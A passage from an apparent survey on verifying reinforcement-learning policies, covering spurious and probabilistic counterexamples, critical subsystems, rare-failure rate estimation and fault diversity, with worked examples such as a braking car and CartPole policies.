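ReachECO removes some false alarms itself. To save time, its verifier merges boxes that fall in the same cell. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging and drops the alarm if the failure disappears. If a failure seems to occur between two decisions, ReachECO recalculates that interval in 100 segments instead of 10 before accepting the failure. The boxes can still be too large after both checks because Kresse and colleagues chose relatively coarse calculations for speed.

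Editing a policy because of a spurious counterexample can still be useful if the aim is a proof. The first docking controller had no violation in its sampled runs, and after the five edits its average reward was the same to three decimal places. A coarser verifier might require edits that reduce the reward more. If its boxes included the unreachable state (1,4), a repair might make the car brake early on runs where accelerating was harmless. Because a counterexample can be spurious, an edited cell was not necessarily a mistake in the original policy.

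The strongest results so far are for small models. ReachECO's cruise-control task has two state variables, and the other two tasks have four each. Longer horizons make its search take more computation, and more variables make both the search and the verification harder. Cascioli and colleagues work with larger discrete problems, but verification often times out on them.

Both methods also depend on the form of the policy. Cascioli and colleagues can change a few leaves because each state uses only one leaf per tree, and Kresse and colleagues can change one cell because each cell has its own action. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning have neither structure. An engineer could train a tree ensemble to imitate such a network, as Cascioli and colleagues did, but the repair would then apply to the ensemble and not to the original network.

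Finally, someone has to supply a model of the environment. Editing the leaves requires only a list of faults, but finding those faults and proving the edited policy safe require knowing where each action can lead. The cruise-control model allows braking at 100 metres per second squared, roughly ten times what ordinary car brakes achieve, so an action that leaves just enough room to stop in the model would cause a collision on a real road.

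## Counterexamples to probability bounds

A single trace that ends in a crash refutes "never crash", however unlikely the trace is, but it usually can't refute "crash with probability at most 0.10", because that specification allows some crashes. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) therefore defines a counterexample to such a bound as a set of failing paths whose probabilities add up to more than the bound.

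### The Markov chain of a policy

To add up these probabilities, the verifier needs a probability for every path. Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses a in s. Fixing the policy in its environment gives

P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over all actions a.

The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Suppose the car crashes on an icy stretch of road with probability 0.05 if it brakes and 0.30 if it coasts. If the policy brakes with probability 0.7 and coasts with probability 0.3, the chain moves from this state to a crash with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125.

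The probability of a path is the product of its steps:

P(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) = P_π(s₀, s₁) · P_π(s₁, s₂) · … · P_π(sₙ₋₁, sₙ).

Each failing path stops at its first failed state, so no crash counts twice. If episodes can begin in several states, an extra initial state leads to each of them with the probability that an episode starts there.

A path in the chain lists states but not actions, so it merges traces that differ only in their actions. On the icy stretch, the trace with braking has probability 0.035 and the trace with coasting has probability 0.09, both below the bound of 0.10. The path that combines them has probability 0.125, which exceeds the bound.

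### Three paths, six paths or infinitely many

Suppose a policy's crash probability must be at most 0.10, and the policy has exactly three crash paths, with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. These add up to 0.11, but no two of them add up to more than 0.09, so a counterexample to the bound needs all three. Replaying the paths would confirm that each crash is possible, but not that its probability is right. If the true probability of the first path were 0.05, the total would be exactly 0.10 and the policy would meet the bound.

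Loops can make the set much larger. Suppose that at a junction the car crashes with probability 0.25, gets through safely with probability 0.25, and waits with probability 0.5, after which it faces the same situation again. The path that waits n times before crashing has probability 0.5ⁿ × 0.25.

| Crash paths included | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.46875 |
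| 5 | 0.484375 |
| 6 | 0.4921875 |

Refuting the bound "at most 0.49" takes six crash paths. The policy also violates the bound "below 0.5", because all its crash paths together have probability 0.5. However, no finite set of crash paths is enough to refute that bound, because the total probability of any finite set is less than 0.5.

Han and colleagues prove that a violated "at most" bound always has a finite counterexample. Only strict bounds such as "below 0.5" can require infinitely many paths. In a model with finitely many states, a limit on the number of steps removes this exception, because only finitely many paths fit within the limit.

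### Most probable paths first

Han and colleagues define the smallest counterexample as the one with the fewest paths and, among sets of that size, the highest total probability. Taking the most probable failing paths first produces it. To find these paths, they give each transition with probability p the length −log p. Adding lengths then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest, and standard shortest-path algorithms can find it. The search adds the next shortest paths in order until their total probability exceeds the bound.

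*Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) works through a nine-state chain with a probability bound of 0.4. The four most probable failing paths have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The first three add up to 0.4375, which exceeds the bound. The fourth could replace the third because they are equally probable.

The true probability of failure in this chain is 11/12, or about 0.92. If an engineer made all three paths harmless and changed nothing else, the chain would still fail with probability 0.48, which violates the bound. The search stops once it refutes the specification, so its result is not a complete list of what needs fixing.

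Ábrahám and colleagues also describe a method by Debbi and Bourahla for deciding which states on the paths to examine first. It gives each possible cause the weight

(probability of the counterexample's paths through that state) × 1/(1 + k),

where k is the number of other changes needed before changing this one would bring the remaining paths within the bound. With the three paths above, k is 0 for every cause on a crash path, since removing any one path is enough. A cause in a state shared by the second and third paths would have weight 0.05, slightly less than the 0.06 for one found only on the first.

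### When the list becomes unreadable

Paths that differ only in how often they go round a loop describe the same behaviour, so they add little information to a counterexample. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) illustrates this with a three-state chain that reaches its target with a small probability ε on each round. The first n paths have total probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so for ε = 0.01, refuting the bound "at most 0.999" takes 688 paths.

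Han and colleagues found that the number of paths grew even faster in a protocol that elects a leader among computers arranged in a ring. Each computer draws a number at random, and the computer with the highest unique number wins. If no number is unique, they all draw again. With four computers and two possible numbers, 8 of the 16 possible draws produce a leader. Eight paths therefore end in the first round, 64 in the second and 512 in the third, while their combined probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. When the researchers allowed more numbers, the lists grew to millions of paths.

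Ranking individual paths by probability can also hide the main problem. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) points out that the most probable path may not represent the most likely kind of violation. Suppose one crash path involves a failed sensor and has probability 0.03. In 40 other paths, each with probability 0.002, the car waits for various lengths of time and then pulls out in front of a truck. The sensor failure ranks first, but the truck collisions have a total probability of 0.08.

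In *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008) group paths likely to give an engineer similar information. Their method replaces each group of states that forms loops with direct transitions to the states that follow it, so paths that differ only in how many times they go around a loop become one.

Han and colleagues use regular expressions, a notation in which a star means "repeated any number of times". At the junction, the expression "wait* crash" covers every crash path, and its probability is

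1/(1 − 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.5.

This one expression replaces the six paths that refute "at most 0.49" and also describes the infinite set of paths that refutes "below 0.5". For larger models the expressions can become long, and even approximating the length of the shortest one is computationally hard. Han and colleagues therefore use rules of thumb to look for short expressions with high probability.

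### Critical parts of the model

A verifier can return the part of the model where the failures happen instead of listing paths. A critical subsystem is a subset of the states and transitions, with their original probabilities, in which the probability of failure still exceeds the bound. Transitions outside the subsystem count as harmless, so the full model's probability of failure is at least as high as the subsystem's.

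In the junction example, the subsystem contains the junction state, the crash state, and the transitions for waiting and crashing. It fails with probability 0.5, so it refutes both "at most 0.49" and "below 0.5" without listing any paths.

A critical subsystem can never be larger than the model, whereas a list of paths can be. The subsystem shows an engineer where to look, but not which paths through that region are most likely. It may also contain most of the model, in which case it does little to help locate the problem.

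Finding the smallest subsystem is NP-complete, even for a Markov chain, according to *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019). *The COMICS Tool* (2012) describes a faster approach that collects the most probable paths, or fragments of them, until their states and transitions form a critical subsystem, which may not be the smallest. *SWITSS* (2020) describes a tool that offers both exact and approximate searches.

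A counterexample can be even more compact if it refers to the model's description. Engineers often write a large model as a short list of commands, such as "if the road is icy and the car brakes, it crashes with probability 0.05", from which software generates the states. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) looks for the smallest set of commands that break the bound by themselves. Any correction to the model therefore has to change at least one of these commands. Finding the smallest set is again NP-complete. If the commands describe only the environment, they can show which situations make failure possible, but not what is wrong inside a trained network.

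### A violation by some policy or by the trained one

A verifier can also check an environment without fixing the policy. The bound then holds only if every possible policy meets it, and a counterexample consists of a policy and a set of failing paths it produces. As the icy stretch example shows, such a counterexample may be unrelated to the trained policy.

| Policy on the icy stretch | Crash probability | "At most 0.10" |
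|---|---|---|
| always brakes | 0.05 | met |
| coasts with probability 0.1 | 0.075 | met |
| coasts with probability 0.3 | 0.125 | violated |
| always coasts | 0.30 | violated |

The environment violates the bound because a policy that always coasts would crash too often. The violation does not depend on which policy the engineers trained, so it is not evidence against a trained policy that always brakes.

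All the paths in the counterexample must come from the same policy. In another example by Ábrahám and colleagues, a search finds eight failing paths whose probabilities add up to 1.935. The total exceeds 1 because some of these paths require different actions at the same point, so no single policy can produce them all. The most probable group that a single policy can produce contains three paths with a total probability of 0.76, just above the bound of 0.75.

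The counterexamples that Ji and Filieri use for safer training concern violations by some policy. They adapt the search for critical commands so that it selects individual transitions of a small model:

minimise the total weight of the selected transitions, subject to

- p(s₀) > λ, where p(s) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s and λ is the bound,
- at most one chosen action in each state,
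- p(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′) for the chosen action a, summed over the selected transitions.

The solver chooses the actions here, not the trained policy. Ji and Filieri bring the solver's choices closer to the policy's by giving lower weights to actions with higher estimated future reward, which the agent is more likely to take. But the solver must still satisfy p(s₀) > λ. Even if the agent always braked on the icy stretch, the solver would choose coasting, however low the agent's estimate for that action, because braking can't violate the bound of 0.10.

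This suits their purpose, because an agent that is still exploring may try coasting. The same counterexample would be weak evidence about a finished policy. The small model is also approximate, because its probabilities are frequencies from the agent's recorded moves and its unsafe regions may include some safe states, with a limit of 5% in three of the tasks and 15% in the Mars task.

The approximation keeps the problem manageable, as the models had between 30 and 149 states and the optimisation problem took under 4 seconds to solve on average on every task. The method could find several different counterexamples by forbidding some of the transitions it had already selected. It found between 6 and 21 on average in each offline training phase.

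Gross and Spieker build the Markov chain of a trained policy to check whether the policy breaks a probability bound. Starting from the initial state, they get the network's action probabilities, add every action with nonzero probability, and repeat this for each new state. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of the event that the bound covers. They also calculate this probability for the environment without a fixed policy.

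| Game and event | Trained policy | Environment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: collides | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column gives the highest probability that any policy could produce. In Avoidance, where an agent must dodge two moving obstacles, the specification "collide within 100 steps with probability at most 0.9" would fail for the environment, although the trained policy meets it. Engineers who checked only the environment would therefore reject a policy that satisfies the specification.

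In Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a busy road, so a high probability of crossing is good. The 1.0 means that some policy is certain to cross, so the trained policy's failures are avoidable. A specification such as "cross with probability at least 0.9" sets a lower bound. Han and colleagues refute lower bounds by reversing them, so a counterexample here would be a set of paths on which the chicken never crosses, with a total probability above 0.1.

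Checking the trained policy takes longer than checking the environment alone. For Avoidance, it took 1,325 seconds instead of 2, and nearly all of the 1,325 seconds went to building the chain. The method works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs, but it requires discrete states, discrete actions and a policy without memory.

Storm returns a probability, which doesn't show how the failures happen. Finding failing paths or a critical subsystem takes a separate calculation after the check. Gross and Spieker's method already produces a Markov chain, so engineers could run that calculation directly on the chain, and every failing path they found would be one the trained policy can produce.

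A subsystem can also show that every policy breaks a bound. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* covers this case by considering both the lowest and highest probability of an event that any policy can achieve. On the icy stretch, the lowest crash probability is 0.05. If the specification allowed at most 0.04, even a car that always braked would violate it, so retraining could not fix the problem.

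## What one counterexample says about typical behaviour

The braking car's failing trace proves that the policy can crash. It would show that the policy tends to crash only if the trace were typical of the policy's runs, and a counterexample gives no evidence of that. The verifier returned this trace because it fails, regardless of how common it is, and one failure is compatible with almost any failure rate.

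### One trace, any rate

With a deterministic policy and model, each start state either leads to a violation or doesn't. Let F be the set of start states that do, and let μ(s) be the probability that an episode begins in s. Then

P(violation) = Σ μ(s), summed over all s in F.

The trace proves that its first state is in F, but it gives no information about μ or the rest of F. For the car, F contains only (10,2), so the crash probability equals the share of episodes that start there.

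| Episodes that start at d = 10 | Crash probability | Trace from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | (10,2), (7,3), (3,4), (0,3), (−2,2) |
| 1 in 9 | 11.1% | the same |
| all | 100% | the same |

The verifier receives a list of permitted starts without their probabilities, so it can't distinguish these cases.

When states are real numbers, a single start state usually has probability 0, so one trace doesn't give a failure rate even if μ is known. Nearby starts often fail too, especially if the violation is clear, but finding the extent of the failing region takes further work. If chance affects the run, the probability of the trace is a lower bound on the violation probability, and adding the probabilities of other failing paths raises that bound.

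### How the search affects the evidence

Suppose policy A violates its specification in half of all episodes and policy B in one out of 10 million. An engineer runs one random episode of one of these policies, without knowing which, and observes a violation. A violation is 5 million times as likely with A as with B, so this is strong evidence that the policy is A.

A verifier that finds a violation whenever one exists would return a failing trace for both policies, so a failing trace from it is no evidence for A over B.

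Random falsification can provide some evidence about the failure rate if the engineer records how many episodes the search needed. A random search would usually find a failure of A within a few episodes, but would need 10 million on average to find one of B. The number of episodes a guided search needs doesn't reflect the failure rate in this way. Le and colleagues, for example, report that their risk-guided search found significantly more violations than two other kinds of search. If different searches find different numbers of violations in the same policy, the engineer can't take any of those numbers as its failure rate.

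The search also affects which failure people see. Bak and Tran's backward search on ACAS Xu found a collision with a slow intruder, but every collision in their random encounters at equal altitude involved a fast intruder. Someone who saw only the collision from the backward search would have the wrong idea of a typical one.

### Six CartPole policies with near-maximal returns

The opposite mistake is to infer from good average performance that a policy never fails. König and colleagues tested six CartPole policies, three of them decision trees that imitate a neural network and three trained directly. Each averaged a return of at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. A policy earns a point for every step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre, so the reward measures exactly what the safety specification requires.

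None of the six policies passed verification for 200 steps, although all passed for the first 10, the horizon used in earlier work. Because the verifier can raise false alarms, the researchers also looked for real failures by simulation, and they report finding them in two policies. For one of these, a tree called d10, only 12 of 100 million sampled start states led to a violation before step 200.

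Failures this rare have almost no effect on the average. A failing episode loses at most 500 points, so they lower d10's expected return by at most

500 × 12/100,000,000 = 0.00006 points.

They are also very unlikely to turn up in an ordinary test. If the violation probability is r, the chance that n independent episodes include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For d10, r is about 0.00000012, so the chance for 1,000 episodes is

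1 − (1 − 0.00000012)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012,

or 0.012%. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, (1 − r)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 25 million episodes.

This figure is approximate because 12 failures are too few to determine r precisely. A 95% confidence interval for r is about 6 to 21 failures per 100 million episodes, so the number of episodes needed could be from about 14 to 48 million.

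It would be wrong to call d10 safe, and equally wrong to say that it usually drops the pole.

### What a test without failures can rule out

A test without failures still limits how high the violation probability can plausibly be. If the true probability were p, the chance of n episodes without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

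The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |
| 100 million | 0.000003% |

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3%, which is still 25,000 times d10's estimated violation probability. The same bound applies to the original controller in ReachECO's Car2D task, which had no violations in 1,000 sampled runs. Sampling can never lower the bound to zero, so it can't prove that a policy never fails.

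The rule holds only if the episodes are independent, their starting conditions are distributed as they will be in use, and the test played no part in choosing the policy. Suppose an engineer tests 100 policies for 100 episodes each, and every policy has a true violation probability of 3%. About five will pass without a violation by luck. The rule would give each of those five an upper bound of 2.95%, which is below the true probability. Testing the chosen policies again on new episodes avoids this problem.

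### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding a counterexample completes only the first task.

The simplest way to estimate the probability is to draw episodes from the start distribution and divide the number of failures by the number of episodes. If failures are rare, the relative error of this estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures seen. For d10, which had 12 failures, the relative error is 29%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100 failures, or more than 800 million episodes.

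Importance sampling needs fewer episodes because it deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of conditions x in normal use and q(x) their probability in the test, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the tests i that fail.

Suppose one car episode in 1,000 normally starts at d = 10, but the engineer starts half of the test episodes there. In 1,000 tests, about 500 crash, and each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. Without the weights, the estimate would be 500/1,000, or 50%.

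Failures that occur during VESPA's retraining would need the same correction, because half of its episodes begin in regions taken from counterexamples.

The method depends on a good choice of q. If the test distribution never produces some kind of failure, the estimate omits it. If it produces one very rarely, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high, because the few failures that appear have very large weights.

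*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) chooses tests using a surrogate, a model that predicts from earlier results which conditions will cause failure. The method draws some new tests from the predicted failure region, weighted by how likely the conditions are in operation. It first locates the boundary of the failure region where conditions are likely, and leaves the less likely parts until later because they contribute little to the failure probability.

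### Counting the violating inputs

A verifier can also measure how much of the input space violates a property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate of a network as

VR = (permitted inputs that violate the property) / (all permitted inputs).

Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If the box contains only one kind of input, the method counts the whole box as violating or safe. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. In a small example with two inputs, 8,951 of 10,201 points violate the property, a rate of 87.7%.

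Counting violations is at least as hard as finding one, and usually much harder in practice. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took three to four hours with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also developed a randomised method:

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
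2. Keep one side at random and discard the other. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly.
3. After s cuts, multiply the count by 2ˢ, since each cut removed about half of the violations. Lower the result slightly as a safety margin.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 350 times and keep the smallest result as a lower bound.

One repetition can easily give a result that is too high, but the final bound is wrong only if all 350 do, which has a less than 1% chance of happening. Uneven cuts make the bound less precise but don't invalidate it. Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

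They applied this to a property that 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate. For one network, between 2.35% and 5.22% of the permitted inputs violate it, whereas an ordinary verifier would have returned only one such input. They suggest using these rates to choose the safest of several networks. But the intervals for the five ACAS Xu networks in their main results all overlap, so we can't tell from these results which of the five is safest.

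A violation rate also gives every input equal weight, although some inputs occur far more often than others when the policy is in use. Suppose a property forbids the car from accelerating at speeds 3 and 4 when the wall is 0 to 7 units away. This covers 16 states, and the policy accelerates in one of them, (7,3), so the violation rate is 6.25%. The rate is the same whether every episode reaches (7,3) or none does.

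Counting start states comes closer to a failure rate than counting single inputs. On MountainCarContinuous, König and colleagues initially proved 55.7% of start regions safe, and the regions all have the same width. If episodes are equally likely to begin anywhere in the range these regions cover, the violation probability is therefore at most 44.3% on average. False alarms can only make this bound too high.

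Other methods look for the regions that contain the violations. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark states from which a fixed controller will stay safe, and search for states that it marks wrongly. They argue that isolated violations reveal little about the shape of the failure set, and that a local search can miss violations elsewhere. They check random samples, train many decision trees to separate violating states from the rest, and keep the regions that the trees consistently classify as violating. They aim to cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%, with high confidence.

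Coverage of 95% means that the regions contain at least 95% of the violating volume, not that 95% of states are violating. Clement and colleagues use the regions only to find training examples and check each sampled state exactly before using it. A separate verifier must then confirm the final network.

### What a typical failure looks like

Engineers may also want to know what usually happens when the policy fails. The distribution of failures answers this. For a run τ that violates the specification, it gives the probability

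P(τ | violation) = P(τ)/P(violation),

and it gives 0 to every other run. Suppose a policy fails from two start states, which occur in 0.1% and 0.9% of episodes. Then 10% of failures come from the first and 90% from the second. If both starts became 100 times rarer, these percentages would stay the same. The distribution of failures therefore shows which failure is typical, but not how often the policy fails.

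Sampling from this distribution is difficult when failures are rare, because most ordinary runs have to be thrown away. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) compares a gradient-based method for finding failures with two others, including ordinary random sampling. It measures the share of samples that fail, how probable those failures are, how widely they are spread, and the computation time.

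The last measure places a grid over the possible sequences of disturbances:

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, g)/g.

Here n is the number of grid points, g is the distance between neighbouring points, and dⱼ is the distance from point j to the nearest failure found. The value is 1 if there is a failure at every grid point, and 0 if every point is at least one grid spacing from the nearest failure. A method that kept finding the same likely failure could score well on the first two measures but would score badly on this one. The share of samples that fail measures the sampling method, since a better method raises it without any change in the policy.

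The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers sampling methods for analysing failures of autonomous systems. Even with a good sample, someone still has to work out what the failures have in common. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* notes that example failures come without a high-level description, and develops a search for such descriptions, written in signal temporal logic as conditions on the disturbances that produce a failure.

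### Many traces can share one fault

A search that returns hundreds of counterexamples may have found the same problem hundreds of times. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for different kinds of failure instead of as many similar car crashes as possible.

Mazouni and colleagues use a method called quality diversity, in which each test is a start state. The search runs the policy from that state and records the total reward and a short description of the policy's behaviour. It keeps the test with the lowest reward for each kind of behaviour and creates new tests by randomly changing the ones it has kept. A variant, novelty search, ignores the reward and looks only for new behaviour. In experiments on three tasks, they found more diverse failures than an existing policy-testing tool did, without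 needing more tests.

Even failures that look different can have the same cause. Suppose the braking car could also start from the other states in this table.

| Start | Run | Actions before the crash | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (7,3), (3,4), (0,3), (−2,2) | 4 | 4 |
| (13, 0) | (12,1), (10,2), (7,3), (3,4), (0,3), (−2,2) | 6 | 4 |
| (12, 3) | (10,2), (7,3), (3,4), (0,3), (−2,2) | 5 | 4 |
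| (14, 5) | (10,4), (7,3), (3,4), (0,3), (−2,2) | 5 | 5 |

All four runs contain the same fault, the acceleration at (7,3), although the car starts from a standstill in one run and is already travelling at speed 5 in another. Braking at (7,3) would prevent all four crashes. A search that grouped runs by length and top speed would report four kinds of failure. Grouping them by a different feature, such as the last state in which the car accelerated, would put them all together.

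The number of faults is also a poor measure of how often a policy fails. Cascioli and colleagues' two block-stacking policies had 1 and 15 known faults, yet they could fail from almost the same share of start states. One fault can cause more failures than a dozen others if many runs reach it and few reach the others.

### When one rare failure is enough

How often a policy fails under ordinary conditions matters little if an adversary can choose the start state, because a single failing start is enough to make the policy fail every time. The failure rate for d10 would then be 100% rather than 0.000012%. The Go program KataGo was similarly vulnerable to opponents trained to exploit it.

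Large deployments also make rare failures likely. At d10's estimated rate, a million episodes a day would produce a failure about every eight days. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm, since a fallen pole in a simulation does no harm but a collision every eight days would be a serious problem.

A fault may also affect more situations than the trace suggests. If every episode began from a standstill at d = 13, the crash rate would rise from one in nine, or one in a thousand, to 100% without any change to the policy. The original trace never visits (13,0), but it contains the fault that would cause these crashes. An estimate of the failure rate is valid only for the start distribution used to compute it, and changing that distribution leaves the fault in the policy until someone corrects it.

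### A wall that random tests rarely reach

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies how an event can be rare in testing and common in use. Its failures come from an incorrect world model, a program that predicts what an action will do, rather than from a trained policy. A planner uses the program to choose actions, and engineers accept the program if it correctly predicts a sample of random runs.

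In the simplest experiment, a cart can move left towards a small reward or right towards a larger one that is blocked by a wall. The program omits the wall but is otherwise exact, so it passes the test whenever none of the random runs hits the wall. If each run hits the wall with probability r, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, the same calculation as for d10.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 random runs all miss it | Planned runs that hit the wall |
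|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% | 100% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 3.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 100% |

The planner hits the wall in every run because the program predicts that the cart can reach the larger reward. It drives right, gets stuck and keeps driving right for the rest of the episode. With the wall at position 10, someone who tested only random actions would estimate the risk of hitting it at 0.24%, although the planner is practically certain to hit it. A planner with the correct model went left and never hit the wall in these tests.

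The formula is exact but simple. The more useful result is that the test can sample very different states from those the planner queries. In a related calculation, Aguilar Martín shows that the sampling test can rule out certain smooth errors in one region of the cart's state space, but only 1.9% of the planner's queries to the program fall in that region.

The 100% figures are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. The main experiments had 20 planned runs per wall position, and Aguilar Martín designed the rewards so that a planner unaware of the wall would drive into it. An omission that made a valuable route look worse would keep the planner away from it. The systems are also very simple: a cart, a pendulum and a point moving in a plane.

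A larger test with 100 runs confirmed that the planner got stuck, but weakened a claim that it did worse than random actions. On the cart, random actions had a higher average return because a few lucky runs raised it, but the planner did better in 86 of the 100 paired runs. An average can also hide a rare failure among thousands of good CartPole episodes.

Aguilar Martín also had language models write the programs from sampled runs, which tests whether a few examples of a rare event are enough to work out where it happens. When the samples included contact with a one-dimensional boundary, such as the wall, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the boundary enclosed a region in a plane, such as a disc, they recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts, and most often wrote a threshold on one coordinate instead. In one version with more varied examples, a three-line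 calculation that assumed a circle recovered the region from every sample, so the examples contained enough information for a method given the shape in advance.
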